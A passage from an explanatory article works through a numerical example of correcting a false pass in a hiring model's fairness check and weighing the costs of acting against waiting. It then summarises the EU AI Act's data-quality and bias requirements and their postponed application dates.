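The company therefore invites 100 randomly chosen untested applicants from each group to take the test, and 20 pass in group A and 40 in group B. If the same shares of all untested applicants are qualified, that adds 60 qualified people to group A and 200 to group B. The true positive rate is then 77% to 82% in group A and 57% to 63% in group B. The real gap is 14 to 25 points, so the original fairness check gave a false pass. Even if chance had made the sample's pass rate 8 points too low in group A and 10 points too high in group B, the gap would still be more than 5 points.

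The new results also correct the assumed base rates to about 66% and 60%. A perfect model would therefore have a 6-point gap in invitation rates, compared with the current 16 points. Equalizing the invitation rates would be the wrong fix. The company could instead retrain the model with the new test results and keep testing a few rejected applicants in each round.

The false pass would have caused at least 84 qualified people in group B to miss an interview in each round. Group B has about 600 qualified people, and the model invites at most 380 of them. At group A's rate of at least 77%, it would invite at least 464.

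A false alarm would have wasted interviews instead. Suppose none of the untested people could do the job. If the company invited 160 more people from group B to equalize the rates, at most 60 of them would be qualified, so at least 100 of the interviews would be wasted.

These figures can help the company decide how to act when it cannot get more labels. Suppose it considers a qualified person's lost interview five times as bad as a wasted one, and a repair would reach all 84 people. A rough calculation that counts only these two harms favours repairing the model if the chance of a false pass is above

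100 / (100 + 5 × 84) = 19%

For a lender with the same numbers, a false alarm would mean 100 loans that people could not repay. If the lender considered each of these loans three times as bad as refusing a good borrower, the threshold would be 300 / (300 + 84), or 78%. The same evidence could therefore justify acting in hiring but waiting for better data in lending.

The call centre's report should give the invitation rates, the original pass and the corrected range together. It should also state that the corrected range depends on assuming that the test is equally accurate for both groups and that future applicants will resemble last year's.

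### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will make parts of this procedure compulsory for high-risk systems, which include many systems for hiring and assessing creditworthiness. According to Becker and colleagues, datasets for these systems must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for their purpose. Developers must also document the quality of the data.

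Article 10 of the Act also requires developers to examine their data for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. Developers must also state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. Stating these assumptions could be especially useful, because data without clerical errors can still be a record of managers' unfair decisions. The Act does not prescribe a fairness metric or a maximum gap, so developers must still choose and defend their own.

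These duties were due to apply to hiring and credit systems from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect a few days earlier postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the new dates are December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit, and August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.
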